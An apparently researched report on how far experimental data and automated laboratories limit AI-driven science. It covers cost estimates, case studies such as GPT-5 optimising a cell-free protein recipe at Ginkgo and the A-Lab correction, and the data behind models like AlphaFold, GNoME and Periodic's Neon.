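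No published estimate appears to cover how far AI reasoning can replace experiments across the sciences in general. The closest is in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* by Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), who studied research and development in the United States from 1968 to 2019. They measured output by patent applications and estimated an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between research capital, which ranges from computers to particle accelerators, and researchers' labour. With that range, the formula above gives a ceiling on output of 5 to 16 times today's level. They conclude that new ideas have come to require better equipment more than they have become harder to find.

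Their estimate supports the view that experiments are a binding limit, but only indirectly. Patent applications are a rough measure of discovery, and research capital includes the computers that AI runs on as well as laboratory instruments. Most importantly, the data cover only human labour. AI that could reason in ways no researcher can might replace experiments more easily than extra researchers did, or it might run short of experiments sooner because it would generate many more ideas to test.

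The other estimates concern AI research, where an experiment is a training run on a computer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and research compute as the price of compute fell. If all compute is equally useful for research, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, which means researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest models, the elasticity is about zero, and more researchers can't make up for the shortage. Both estimates are based on only 27 yearly observations and assume that research compute was always one third of training compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call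 the findings inconclusive.

The gap between 2.58 and zero comes entirely from what counts as an experiment, which matters for the laboratory sciences too. If a test on a few cells can show whether a drug works, thinking carefully about which cells to test may save a great deal of experimental work, but thought saves much less if only a full trial in patients can show it.

Other economic models choose a value or leave the question open. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of 1 between compute and scientists, then tests how much its results depend on that assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves the full accounting to future work. Even a precise figure for AI research might not apply to chemistry or medicine. Cunningham and colleagues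 point out that AI could become very good at improving algorithms while a lack of data holds back its other abilities.

They also suggest ways to measure the elasticity in AI research that would work just as well for a laboratory. The most reliable, though expensive, is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper one is to ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Budgets also provide evidence. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, adding 1% more of an input that takes 80% of its research spending should raise output by 0.8%. If a company that trained AI on its own experiments published how it divides its spending between chips and laboratories, outsiders would at least learn which of the two its managers believe is holding them back.

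## How automated laboratories produce data, and at what price

In an automated laboratory, machines carry out experiments with little human handling, and software often chooses what to test. In 2004 Ross King and colleagues described an early example, Adam, a "robot scientist" for studying yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose and ran experiments that could distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Adam was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own in this way. Its successor, Eve, looked for drugs. Newer laboratories often use language models for some of this reasoning, which lets them work on a wider range of problems.

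### One experiment from proposal to result

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins without living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. In this method, technicians break open bacteria, keep the extract that contains the protein-making machinery, and add DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients.

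GPT-5 began each round by designing the contents of plates, which are plastic trays with 384 small wells. A full plate tested 78 recipes four times each and kept the remaining wells for controls and calibration. A program then checked that every ingredient was in stock and that the volumes fitted the wells. Some designs failed this check, so the team had GPT-5 write twice as many as the team needed.

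Other software turned each approved design into instructions for the machines. Ginkgo's staff had written the protocols, and GPT-5 chose only what went into each well. The instruments sit in separate carts, each with a robotic arm, and a track carries the plates between them. One machine used sound waves to transfer tiny droplets of the ingredients into the wells, and others added the DNA and the bacterial extract. The plate then usually spent 20 hours at 30°C. The test protein glows green, so an instrument measured the brightness of each well, and software converted that into grams of protein per litre.

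At first GPT-5 received only the protein yields. From the fourth round it also received the control results, the ingredients' batch numbers, any dispensing errors and the actual incubation times, which could reach 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. Without the incubation times, a model might attribute a higher yield to an ingredient when it came from ten extra hours of incubation.

Much of this was easy to automate because every test followed the same steps and ended in one number. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) lists what a new idea needs before machines can test it, including samples, device actions, quality checks and rules for revising the plan. All of these have to work on real instruments.

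### Where people step in and what breaks

Staff at Ginkgo prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also had to make the measurements reliable. In the first round, yields from the same recipe varied by more than 40% within a plate, according to GPT-5's notes. Staff diluted some ingredients so that the machines could dispense them accurately, and changed others that were coming out of solution. The typical variation fell to 17%.

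Few serious design errors by GPT-5 got past the checks. The team found two faulty plates out of 480. In one, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose, so no protein formed.

Other problems come from the physical work. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, describes several in Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a podcast interview. Ginkgo's scientists twice sent a sealed plate to a pipetting robot, which got stuck in the seal. Thick liquids are difficult for robots because a person adjusts the pipette's pressure by eye, while a robot needs the right settings in advance. The laboratory also has to connect instruments from many manufacturers and schedule dozens of experiments on them at once.

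At the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops the work. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the system then alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

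### What produced the 40% saving

The OpenAI–Ginkgo project tested about 36,000 recipes on 580 plates over six months. Its six main rounds used 480 of those plates.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients, many suggested by GPT-5 |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, the benchmark paper, new DNA and better bacterial extract |
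| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Scoring of GPT-5's reasoning against experts' criteria |

The best recipe made the test protein for $422 a gram. The benchmark, which Olsen and colleagues had published in August 2025, was $698. Each figure is the price of a litre of the mixture divided by the protein it yields:

benchmark: $1,676 ÷ 2.4 grams ≈ $698 a gram

new recipe: $1,283 ÷ 3.04 grams ≈ $422 a gram.

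The new mixture was therefore about 23% cheaper per litre and yielded 27% more protein, which together give the 40% saving.

It is harder to determine how much of that saving GPT-5 achieved. In the benchmark recipe, bacterial extract and DNA account for over 90% of the cost. Ginkgo's standard protocol already used less of both, with 25% extract instead of 30% and a little over half the DNA concentration. GPT-5 chose the other ingredients, whose cost fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. Those ingredients account for only about $65 of the $393 saved per litre. The rest came from the lower amounts of extract and DNA, which the protocol had fixed.

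GPT-5 may have contributed more by finding ingredients that kept the yield high despite the smaller amounts of extract and DNA. But yields jumped in the fourth round, just after staff had improved the extract and the DNA. By then, GPT-5 had also received the benchmark paper. The team did not run a conventional search program on the same number of plates for comparison. The team also compared its results with the published benchmark figures instead of testing the two recipes side by side.

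Some evidence favours the model. GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients that the benchmark paper's savings depended on before it saw that paper. Results also kept improving in the last two rounds, after the main changes to the set-up.

The recipe may not work equally well for other proteins. When the team tried one of the best recipes on twelve others, a standard test clearly showed six and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the main result covers one protein and one production system, and that the work needed human oversight.

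The $422 covers only the ingredients, not the robots, staff or GPT-5's computing. The 40% saving is on a product that laboratories use, so it does not show that the research itself became cheaper.

### The A-Lab and its correction

Computers can propose new materials much faster than anyone can make them. EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026) describes a benchmark that produced more than 500 computer-screened candidates. A program that graded the recipes for making them rated only one plausible enough to try in a laboratory.

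The University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run the A-Lab to speed up this step. Robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and scan the products with X-rays. Software compares each scan with the pattern expected from the target material and tries another recipe if the two do not match. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

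Outside researchers questioned whether the compounds were new and whether the X-ray data identified them correctly. Identification is difficult because two different crystals can scatter X-rays almost identically. For example, if two kinds of metal atom swap places at random, the result may be a known material whose X-ray pattern can look much like that of the intended one.

In an *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues withdrew part of the claim. They removed one compound because they had mistakenly included it in the system's training data. They checked the other 40 by hand and confirmed 36, while the X-ray data for the remaining four were inconclusive. If only those 36 count as successes and the removed compound no longer counts as a target, the success rate falls from 71% to 63%. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction system, not necessarily new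 to science. The paper's title now refers to inorganic materials instead of novel ones.

The robots could clearly make most of their target compounds. But the correction does not give the number of compounds that were new to science, which would show whether the laboratory had gone beyond expert level. The laboratory produced the disputed results in 17 days, and correcting them took more than two years. A model trained on them before the correction would have treated four doubtful identifications as successes.

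Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The speed helps only if the results can be checked as quickly, and people had to re-examine the A-Lab's X-ray patterns by hand.

### Nine hypotheses about yeast

King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has rebuilt Eve to work with language models. The university announced the results in September 2026, and *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

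The system began with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. A program searched them for patterns, and a statistical model produced 1,933 hypotheses by linking those patterns to measurements of amino acids inside yeast cells. For example, yeast with less resistance to lithium tends to contain less of the amino acid arginine. If the link is causal, adding arginine should help yeast survive lithium.

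For each hypothesis the system selected, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote several experimental plans. A second agent based on GPT-4o chose the best one, and a person checked that it was safe. A third agent converted the plan into machine-readable form. Robots grew the yeast for 20 hours while tracking its growth, and a mass spectrometer then measured the chemicals inside the cells. Every experiment included a control, usually a different amino acid that the model predicted would have no effect.

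The team evaluated nine hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one with data it already had. Yeast growth changed in the predicted direction in three cases and in the opposite direction in three, with no clear effect in the other three. Arginine did not protect yeast against lithium. Both growth and the level of the amino acid inside the cells changed as predicted in only one case, in which arginine made caffeine more harmful.

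The failures were still useful. Lysine was supposed to make yeast more vulnerable to high concentrations of sugar but instead protected it. In another experiment, glutamate gave some protection against formic acid, but the control, alanine, gave far more. The system analysed the chemical measurements from that experiment and predicted that aminoadipate would help. A further test showed that it partly did, and Brunnsåker and colleagues believe they are the first to show this effect.

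These discoveries are small, but they are new knowledge about nature, whereas the Ginkgo project improved one recipe. Ginkgo's machines tested 36,000 recipes, while the Chalmers laboratory made only 976 chemical measurements, about a third of which checked the instrument's consistency. The number of experiments a laboratory runs is therefore a poor guide to how much it has discovered.

People at Chalmers prepared stock solutions, sometimes carried plates between machines, and moved files between unconnected computers. They also set the limits of the system's search. King and a co-author, Ievgeniia Tiukova, said in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) that such systems will for now add to scientists' work rather than replace it.

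### Does automation give ten times the data per dollar?

Kelly argues that most research money pays for people, space and equipment that often stands idle. By his account, less than 5% of spending in the drug industry and at the US National Institutes of Health goes to reagents, the chemicals and other materials that experiments use up. He expects that share to reach 90% in an automated laboratory, which he says would yield about ten times the data per dollar.

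The figures do not quite match. The table shows the cost of an experiment that uses $1 of reagents. The second row assumes that all other costs fall in proportion as machine use rises from below 20% of the time to 70%, which Kelly says is possible.

| Laboratory | Reagents | Everything else | Data per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, reagents 5% of cost | $1 | $19.00 | 1× |
| Everything in use 3.5 times as much | $1 | $5.43 | 3× |
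| Automated, reagents 50% of cost | $1 | $1.00 | 10× |
| Automated, reagents 90% of cost | $1 | $0.11 | 18× |

The gain would be tenfold if reagents made up half of total cost, and 18-fold if they made up 90%. Even the tenfold gain requires other costs to fall by 95%. Better use of machines gives only about a threefold gain, so the laboratory would also need far fewer staff and much less space per experiment.

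The starting figure of 5% may also be a poor guide to the cost of laboratory work. Kelly's total for the drug industry, $60–80 billion a year, includes regulatory work, and much of drug companies' research spending goes to trials in patients. Laboratory robots save little on either. If reagents made up 20% of the cost of ordinary laboratory work, a laboratory with no other costs would produce only five times as much data per dollar.

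The ingredients for Ginkgo's project with OpenAI would have cost roughly $7,500 at the benchmark recipe's price per litre. Each well held 20 microlitres, so 580 full plates used about 4.5 litres of mixture. Early recipes were probably more expensive, and plates, wasted liquid and other supplies would raise the total. One technician paid $100,000 a year costs $50,000 over six months. Smith and colleagues write that reagents and supplies, not personnel, account for most of the cost of autonomous laboratories. For this project, that can be true only if supplies cost many times as much as the ingredients or if the work took very little staff time.

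Nobody outside Ginkgo appears to have published a measurement of the tenfold gain. King's group, which built Eve, reports in *Genesis* (2024) that Eve's way of choosing compounds outperformed standard drug screening in an economic model. That result concerns choosing better experiments, not making each one cheaper. Lila Sciences, a start-up with its own automated laboratories, says it developed an experimental cancer therapy for about 1% of what the leading effort in the field had cost. Scientific American notes that this claim rests on the company's own case study.

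A gain of about threefold on routine tests seems plausible, since it follows from keeping expensive machines busy. A tenfold gain may be possible where a laboratory repeats one procedure thousands of times, but nobody has yet shown a gain that large in varied research.

### Which costs fall with scale

Idle time is the easiest cost to reduce. Ginkgo built a $47 million system for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and Kelly says the company sold 97 robotic carts to the Department of Energy. If these are the same order, each cart with its share of the system cost about $485,000. Over an assumed life of five years, that is $11 an hour, whether or not the cart is running. Each hour of use costs $55 if the cart runs 20% of the time and $16 if it runs 70% of the time.

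Labour per experiment also falls, mainly when the work is repetitive, because a protocol takes the same time to write whether the laboratory runs it once or a thousand times. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California needs one engineer and one microbiologist for its $1 million automated system, which grows microbes from cattle. At Chalmers, by contrast, each new plan needed its own safety check, so ten times as many hypotheses would have required ten times as many checks.

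The largest laboratories already produce huge amounts of data. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, treats cells with different substances and photographs them under microscopes. Its system can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American. At that rate, the 100 million tests in the earlier cost example would take about 45 weeks instead of nearly 200 years. Recursion can work this fast because each experiment is a standard picture of cells in a tiny well, a method that does not help researchers who need to know how an alloy cracks.

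Reagents are harder to save on, because every extra test uses some, even if bulk buying lowers the price. Smaller wells use less material but can change the result. The cheapest recipe from the OpenAI–Ginkgo project yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. A laboratory that tested recipes only in tiny wells might therefore choose the wrong one for production.

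Handling more samples at once does not shorten incubation either. Ginkgo's mixtures and Chalmers' yeast both typically needed 20 hours. So far this has rarely been the main delay. Ginkgo's last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, and a 20-hour incubation is only 4% of that. Better scheduling could shorten a round considerably before incubation time became the limit.

Some instruments are scarce no matter how much money a laboratory has. Synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays, can sometimes identify materials that an ordinary X-ray machine cannot. The world has only a few dozen, and scientists usually apply months ahead for time on one. Robots can process more samples in each session, but building another synchrotron takes years.

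A laboratory can also produce more data than its staff can interpret. Liam Fedus, who founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, said on the podcast The Frontier, as reported by 机器之心, that this happened soon after the company set up a small laboratory. Its scientists and engineers said they could not make sense of so much data without help. The company also had trouble recording the context of each experiment. It tried having scientists wear cameras, which they disliked, and then switched to voice recordings and uploaded notebooks.

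### Who is building these laboratories

Periodic Labs combines language models, physical simulations and a laboratory in Menlo Park, California. According to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, its main goal is a superconductor that works at high temperatures, and its first laboratory makes materials from powders, as the A-Lab does. Cubuk also co-wrote the A-Lab paper. In September 2026 the company released its first model, which interprets X-ray patterns. It has not announced a new superconductor.

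Investors have nevertheless raised their valuation of Periodic Labs from $1.3 billion to $7.5 billion in less than eight months, according to gentic.news' *Periodic Labs hits $7.5B valuation*, which cites Forbes. The valuation is what investors think the whole company is worth, and only the money it raises can pay for experiments. SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025) lists Nvidia among the backers of the company's first funding round. Nvidia sells AI chips, so it benefits if laboratory companies also buy large amounts of computing.

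Lila Sciences is trying to cover more fields at once. Its *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit* describes chemistry, biology and materials laboratories that work side by side and supply data for training reasoning models. Lila's chief technology officer, Andrew Beam, argues that a shortage of intelligence limits the most important discoveries more than a shortage of experiments does. If he is right, a laboratory that runs more tests without choosing them better will mostly produce small improvements.

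The US government is investing through the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which is meant to link AI models, automated laboratories and data from the national laboratories. It is unrelated to King's *Genesis* project. Scientific American puts its awards at hundreds of millions of dollars and counts the Pacific Northwest system, which opened in December 2025, as part of the programme. So far the programme has reported mostly equipment rather than discoveries.

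All these sums are small compared with what frontier developers spend on computing. Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, and the table shows how long each laboratory budget would last at that rate.

| Project | Money | Time at Anthropic's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Innovative Genomics Institute's cattle-microbe system | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| Ginkgo's system for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory | $47 million | 10 hours |
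| Periodic Labs' seed round | $300 million | 2.7 days |
| Nvidia and Eli Lilly's joint drug laboratory, over five years | up to $1 billion | 9 days |

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic uses much of its computing to serve customers. Periodic's seed round equals 7% of the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on research compute alone in 2025.

Three months of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure would buy about 210 systems like the one at Pacific Northwest, or some 20,000 carts, not counting staff and reagents. Ginkgo's own laboratory in Boston had about 50 carts when Kelly gave the interview, with plans for 100. Manufacturers would have to expand greatly to fill such an order, and someone would have to decide what the carts should test.

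## What models have gained from experimental data so far

AlphaFold is the best-known case of AI learning from laboratory measurements. It learned to predict protein shapes from structures that scientists had determined one at a time over nearly fifty years, so it did not need an automated laboratory.

### AlphaFold and the archive behind it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories traditionally found this shape by purifying the protein, growing crystals of it, scattering X-rays off them and inferring the structure from the resulting pattern, which could take months or years. Since 1971 scientists have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened with seven structures. DeepMind trained the version of AlphaFold it presented in 2020 on structures released up to April 2018,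 when the archive held about 140,000. In a blind contest, its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was just under 1 angstrom, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 angstroms for the next-best method.

The archive's American branch estimates that redoing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, which values those 140,000 structures at $14 billion. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports training the model on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips for about 11 days, which would cost $34,000 at a rental price of $1 per core-hour. Salaries and unsuccessful designs must have cost far more, but even if they brought the total to $100 million, the data would still have cost 140 times as much.

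AlphaFold may not have needed most of the archive of protein structures it was trained on. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues rebuilt the program as *OpenFold* (2024) and trained copies on random subsets of the archive. With all the data, the score for local accuracy, where 1 is perfect, peaked at 0.83 early in training. With 10,000 protein chains, or 7.6% of the total, it passed 0.81. Thirteen times as much data therefore cut the shortfall from a perfect score by only about a tenth. If the shortfall follows a power law in the amount of data, the exponent is roughly 0.04, well below the most pessimistic value in the earlier cost tables. The true exponent is probably higher, because some of the shortfall can never go away, for example where parts of a protein have no fixed shape.

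Even a smaller version of AlphaFold's training set, with ten thousand structures, would cost about $1 billion to determine again. A company starting from nothing could not count on the saving from using a smaller set, because it would have to guess which proteins to measure, whereas a random sample of the existing archive is as varied as the archive itself.

Few other fields have an archive like the Protein Data Bank. Each entry lists atoms and their coordinates, so a developer can train on results from 1985 and 2018 together. The task of predicting those coordinates from a protein's sequence was also clear, and from 1994 a contest called CASP scored predictions against unpublished structures every two years. Governments and charities paid for most of the measurements, and journals came to require authors to deposit their structures, so DeepMind got the data free. AlphaFold also used free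 DNA sequencing data, because comparing a protein with its relatives in other species gives clues about which amino acids touch.

New superconductors have no standard record equivalent to the coordinate list. Their behaviour can depend on impurities, grain size and how fast the furnace cooled, but laboratories record these details in different ways or leave them out. A company that wants consistent records has to produce them at its own expense.

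### Crystals and molecules calculated by the million

Materials researchers have partly worked around the missing archive by calculating properties instead of measuring them. In Google DeepMind's GNoME project, a program proposed new crystals, often by swapping elements in known ones, and a neural network predicted the energy of each. Quantum calculations then checked the most promising candidates, and the results went into the training data for the next round. A crystal counted as stable if no mixture of competing compounds had a lower energy.

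*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that after six rounds, the share of checked candidates that were stable had risen from under 6% to over 80%. This cut the number of calculations needed to find each stable crystal from at least 17 to about 1.25. The network's error in predicting energy fell from 21 to 11 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The network kept improving with more data, and that data included failures, which the published literature mostly lacks.

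GNoME listed 381,000 new crystals as stable, based on an approximate calculation of their stability at absolute zero. Other researchers had independently made only 736 of the structures that the project predicted. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, examined the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Ekin Dogus Cubuk of Periodic Labs helped create GNoME. 机器之心 reports that he and Fedus had noticed that GNoME used no language model and thought the two approaches should be combined.

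The OMol25 collection provides calculated data on molecules, as GNoME's calculations did for crystals. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory says it took 6 billion CPU-hours to produce. At the 5 cents an hour assumed earlier, that would cost $300 million, although Meta ran the calculations on capacity that would otherwise have been idle.

Training a model on such data costs very little. Nequix, a model that predicts energies and forces in crystals, was trained in 100 hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, according to Koker, Kotak and Smidt's *Training a Foundation Model for Materials on a Budget*. That comes to $200 at $2 an hour. Nequix ranked third overall on two benchmarks and cost a twentieth as much to train as comparable models. It learned from a smaller collection than OMol25, but training costs are falling for larger models too. The Chinese model DPA4 topped one of the same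 benchmarks, Matbench Discovery, in June 2026. It reaches a given accuracy with about a tenth of the training its predecessor needed, according to Xinhua's *China's new-generation large atomic model tops performance in materials discovery* (2026).

*Neural scaling of deep chemical models* (Frey, Soklaski and colleagues, 2023) reports a scaling exponent of 0.26 for networks that predict the forces between atoms. If that exponent applies to the amount of training data, halving the error takes about 14 times as many calculations, and halving it three times takes about 3,000 times as many. A developer with 100,000 results would need 300 million for three halvings. These would cost about $1 billion at $3.50 each, the price of a 16-atom calculation, or $30 billion as laboratory tests at $100 each. By this measure, the exponent of 0.3 in the earlier cost example was slightly optimistic. Real measurements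 are also noisier than calculations, and the error may not shrink at the same rate for models trained on them.

A chemist cannot work out how to make a material from accurate energies alone. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, language models search for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would help to cool stacked computer chips. All seven models found new candidates that passed the computer checks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the most, with 4.0 per run, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 3.4. Only one candidate had a plausible recipe, and it came from GPT-5.6 Sol. A larger set of energy calculations would probably not have helped the other models, because they lacked knowledge of which powders react and at what temperature.

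### A hundred million cells

Biologists cannot calculate how a cell will respond to a drug, so they have to treat real cells and measure what happens. In a perturbation experiment, they add a drug or switch a gene on or off, and then count the RNA molecules that each cell has made from each of its genes. A model trained on many such results might predict the effect of treatments that nobody has tried.

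Experimental datasets have grown very quickly. Tahoe-100M, released in 2025, covers about 100 million cells. In *Notes on neural scaling and its value to biology*, kmrasmussen (2025) describes the growth of the largest datasets as exponential but asks whether anyone can turn it into value. A lower loss justifies buying more data only once it reliably improves results on a task that matters, and that link is much less clear in biology than it is for chatbots.

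A model also has fewer distinct experiments to learn from than the number of cells suggests. Tahoe-100M combines roughly 1,100 treatments, each a drug at a particular dose, with 50 cancer cell lines. That makes about 55,000 combinations, with some 1,800 cells in each. The cells in a combination help average out noise, but they all received the same treatment. If we guess that preparing and sequencing a cell costs 1 to 10 cents, the whole dataset cost $1 million to $10 million, or $18 to $180 per combination.

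Large models have struggled to use experimental data to predict what happens when a gene's activity is changed. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared several of them with very simple methods. In one test, biologists had switched on two genes at once, and the simple method combined the separate effects of the two genes. If each doubled the activity of a third gene, the method predicted a fourfold rise. None of the large models did better, although some had been trained on data from millions of cells. They also failed to beat a simple linear model at predicting the effect of changing a gene that was never changed in their training data.

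The same study found that data from other perturbation experiments clearly improved the linear model, while data from untreated cells hardly improved it. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone paying for experiments. A developer who wants to predict the effects of treatments is therefore likely to learn more from a modest number of treated cells than from a very large atlas of untreated ones.

A more favourable result came from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. Its State model was trained on data from more than 100 million treated cells, including those in Tahoe-100M, and Adduri and colleagues (2025) report that it beat simple baselines on the largest datasets. The two findings are compatible because they come from different tests. State was mostly tested on predicting a treatment's effect in one kind of cell from data on the same treatment in other kinds. Ahlmann-Eltze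 and colleagues tested predictions for alterations to genes, or pairs of genes, that were absent from the training data. State's task amounts to filling gaps in a table of drugs and cell types, and more data makes those gaps smaller, but a drug that works in an entirely new way adds an empty row.

### Periodic Neon and its own X-ray patterns

GNoME and State are specialised networks that each do one kind of calculation. Companies such as Periodic Labs hope to train language models on laboratory results, so that the models can also reason about them. Periodic's X-ray model, Neon, has about a trillion parameters. Reading X-ray diffraction patterns is hard because a real sample is usually a mixture, and the peaks from its components overlap. Cao, Liu and colleagues describe a shortage of training data as one of the main constraints on machine learning for these patterns, so they simulated about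 four million. Periodic instead used patterns from its own laboratory.

The main result comes from FrontierXRD, a set of 134 problems that Periodic selected because experts find them difficult. Neon solved 55.3% of them at a little over $4 per problem, according to 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 solved about 40% at around $7 per problem. GPT-6 Astra cost about the same as Fable and scored below Neon. Each correct answer cost about $7 with Neon and $18 with Fable. With only 134 problems, Neon's score could vary by about 8 points either way by chance, but its lead over Fable is probably real.

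All the models compared used the same software tools, built by Periodic, which makes the test fairer. At a similar cost per problem, Periodic's tools solved 3.8 times as many problems as a set-up based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with standard diffraction software. Neon's advantage over Fable with identical tools was only about 1.4 times. On these figures, better software helped more than training on laboratory data, and a rival could copy the software without building a laboratory.

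It is also unclear how much of the remaining 1.4 comes from the experiments. Neon's extra training mixed laboratory data with scientific papers and computer code, and reinforcement learning followed. Comparing Neon with Fable cannot isolate the effect of the laboratory data, because the two models differ in almost everything else. That would require comparing Neon with a copy trained in the same way on everything except the laboratory data.

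To guard against memorisation, Periodic also tested Neon on 198 further problems about chemical systems that it had removed from the training data. Neon led on those too, although the company concedes that they are easier. Neon has therefore learned something about reading patterns that carries over to unfamiliar compounds. If the patterns in both tests came from the same machines as the training data, part of its lead could still reflect familiarity with those machines. Periodic also designed the test and reported the results itself.

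Skill with one instrument is much narrower than general scientific ability. A model that reads diffraction patterns well can identify what came out of the furnace, which is useful in a laboratory that produces more samples than its staff can interpret, but choosing what to put into the furnace takes a different skill. Periodic could test whether training had a wider effect by giving Neon data from an instrument not used in its training, such as one that measures magnetism, or by comparing how many experiments a chemist needs with and without its advice.

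There is better evidence for the reverse, that general ability helps a model learn from specialised data. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares the general scientific model of the same name, which has a trillion parameters, with Biology-Instruction, a specialist model trained on the same biological dataset. The general model scored 78 on predicting how brightly proteins glow, against 2.6 for the specialist, and 73 against 20 on classifying enzymes. Its developers had rewritten the data in more fluent language, so size may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the value of a dataset evidently depends on the model that learns from it. A company that buys experiments now may get much more out of them by training a better model on the data in two years, provided it recorded what each experiment was for.

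Neon's final training used a modest amount of computing, peaking at 1,300 H200 chips. If all of them ran for a month at $3 per chip per hour, the training cost under $3 million, or about 1% of the $300 million that Periodic raised in its first round. The laboratory data took a few months to collect, and the company's whole training collection, including papers and code, has been doubling in size every month. If Periodic published Neon's score after each doubling, outsiders could soon estimate the missing exponent for real diffraction data. That would be far more informative about the cost of going further than a single result in which Neon outscored GPT-6 Astra.

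### Lila's trillions of tokens

Lila Sciences has produced "trillions of scientific reasoning and data tokens", according to *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (Beam, 2026). Beam compares this with an internet of about 15 trillion tokens and mentions discoveries in fields from gene editing to catalysts. The announcement includes no test scores or comparison model, so it doesn't show what Lila's models learned from the data.

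The token count is a poor substitute because it includes reasoning, which a model can write in any quantity about a single experiment. Instruments also differ in how much they record. One run of a large DNA sequencer can read more than 10 trillion letters, while a test of whether an alloy cracks at 900 degrees may produce a single yes or no, and the second result could be worth more. The comparison with the internet also uses a low figure for the internet. Fedus has used a similar one, 10 trillion tokens, but estimates by Villalobos and colleagues imply 50 to 200 trillion tokens of usable web text.

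A count of independent experiments and a score on problems from outside Lila would be easier to interpret. The most useful number would be how much that score fell if the company left its own data out of training.

### Proteins from a general model

In 2025 OpenAI worked with Retro Biosciences, a start-up that studies ageing, on GPT-4b micro, a small model trained mostly on protein sequences, along with information about their evolution and function. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that larger versions trained on more data improved predictably on computer tests, much as language models do. OpenAI warned that such tests are often a poor guide to real-world usefulness, so the partners also tested the model's designs in the laboratory. The model had redesigned proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells, and its versions raised the signs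 of that change more than 50-fold.

A year later, OpenAI used its general models to design proteins. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes designs the models produced through reasoning and code. For the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins, with the intended binding site marked on each. It wrote programs to design small proteins to fit those sites. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, then chose amino acids that should fold into each shape, and other specialised models selected the best candidates. The company Onava made and tested them.

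Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Every target had at least one success, but *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026) lists 18 of the 35 for the immune protein IL-17A and only one for TrkA. In the second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for proteins that already bound.

| What GPT-6.2 designed | Tested | Bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes of new small proteins, five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
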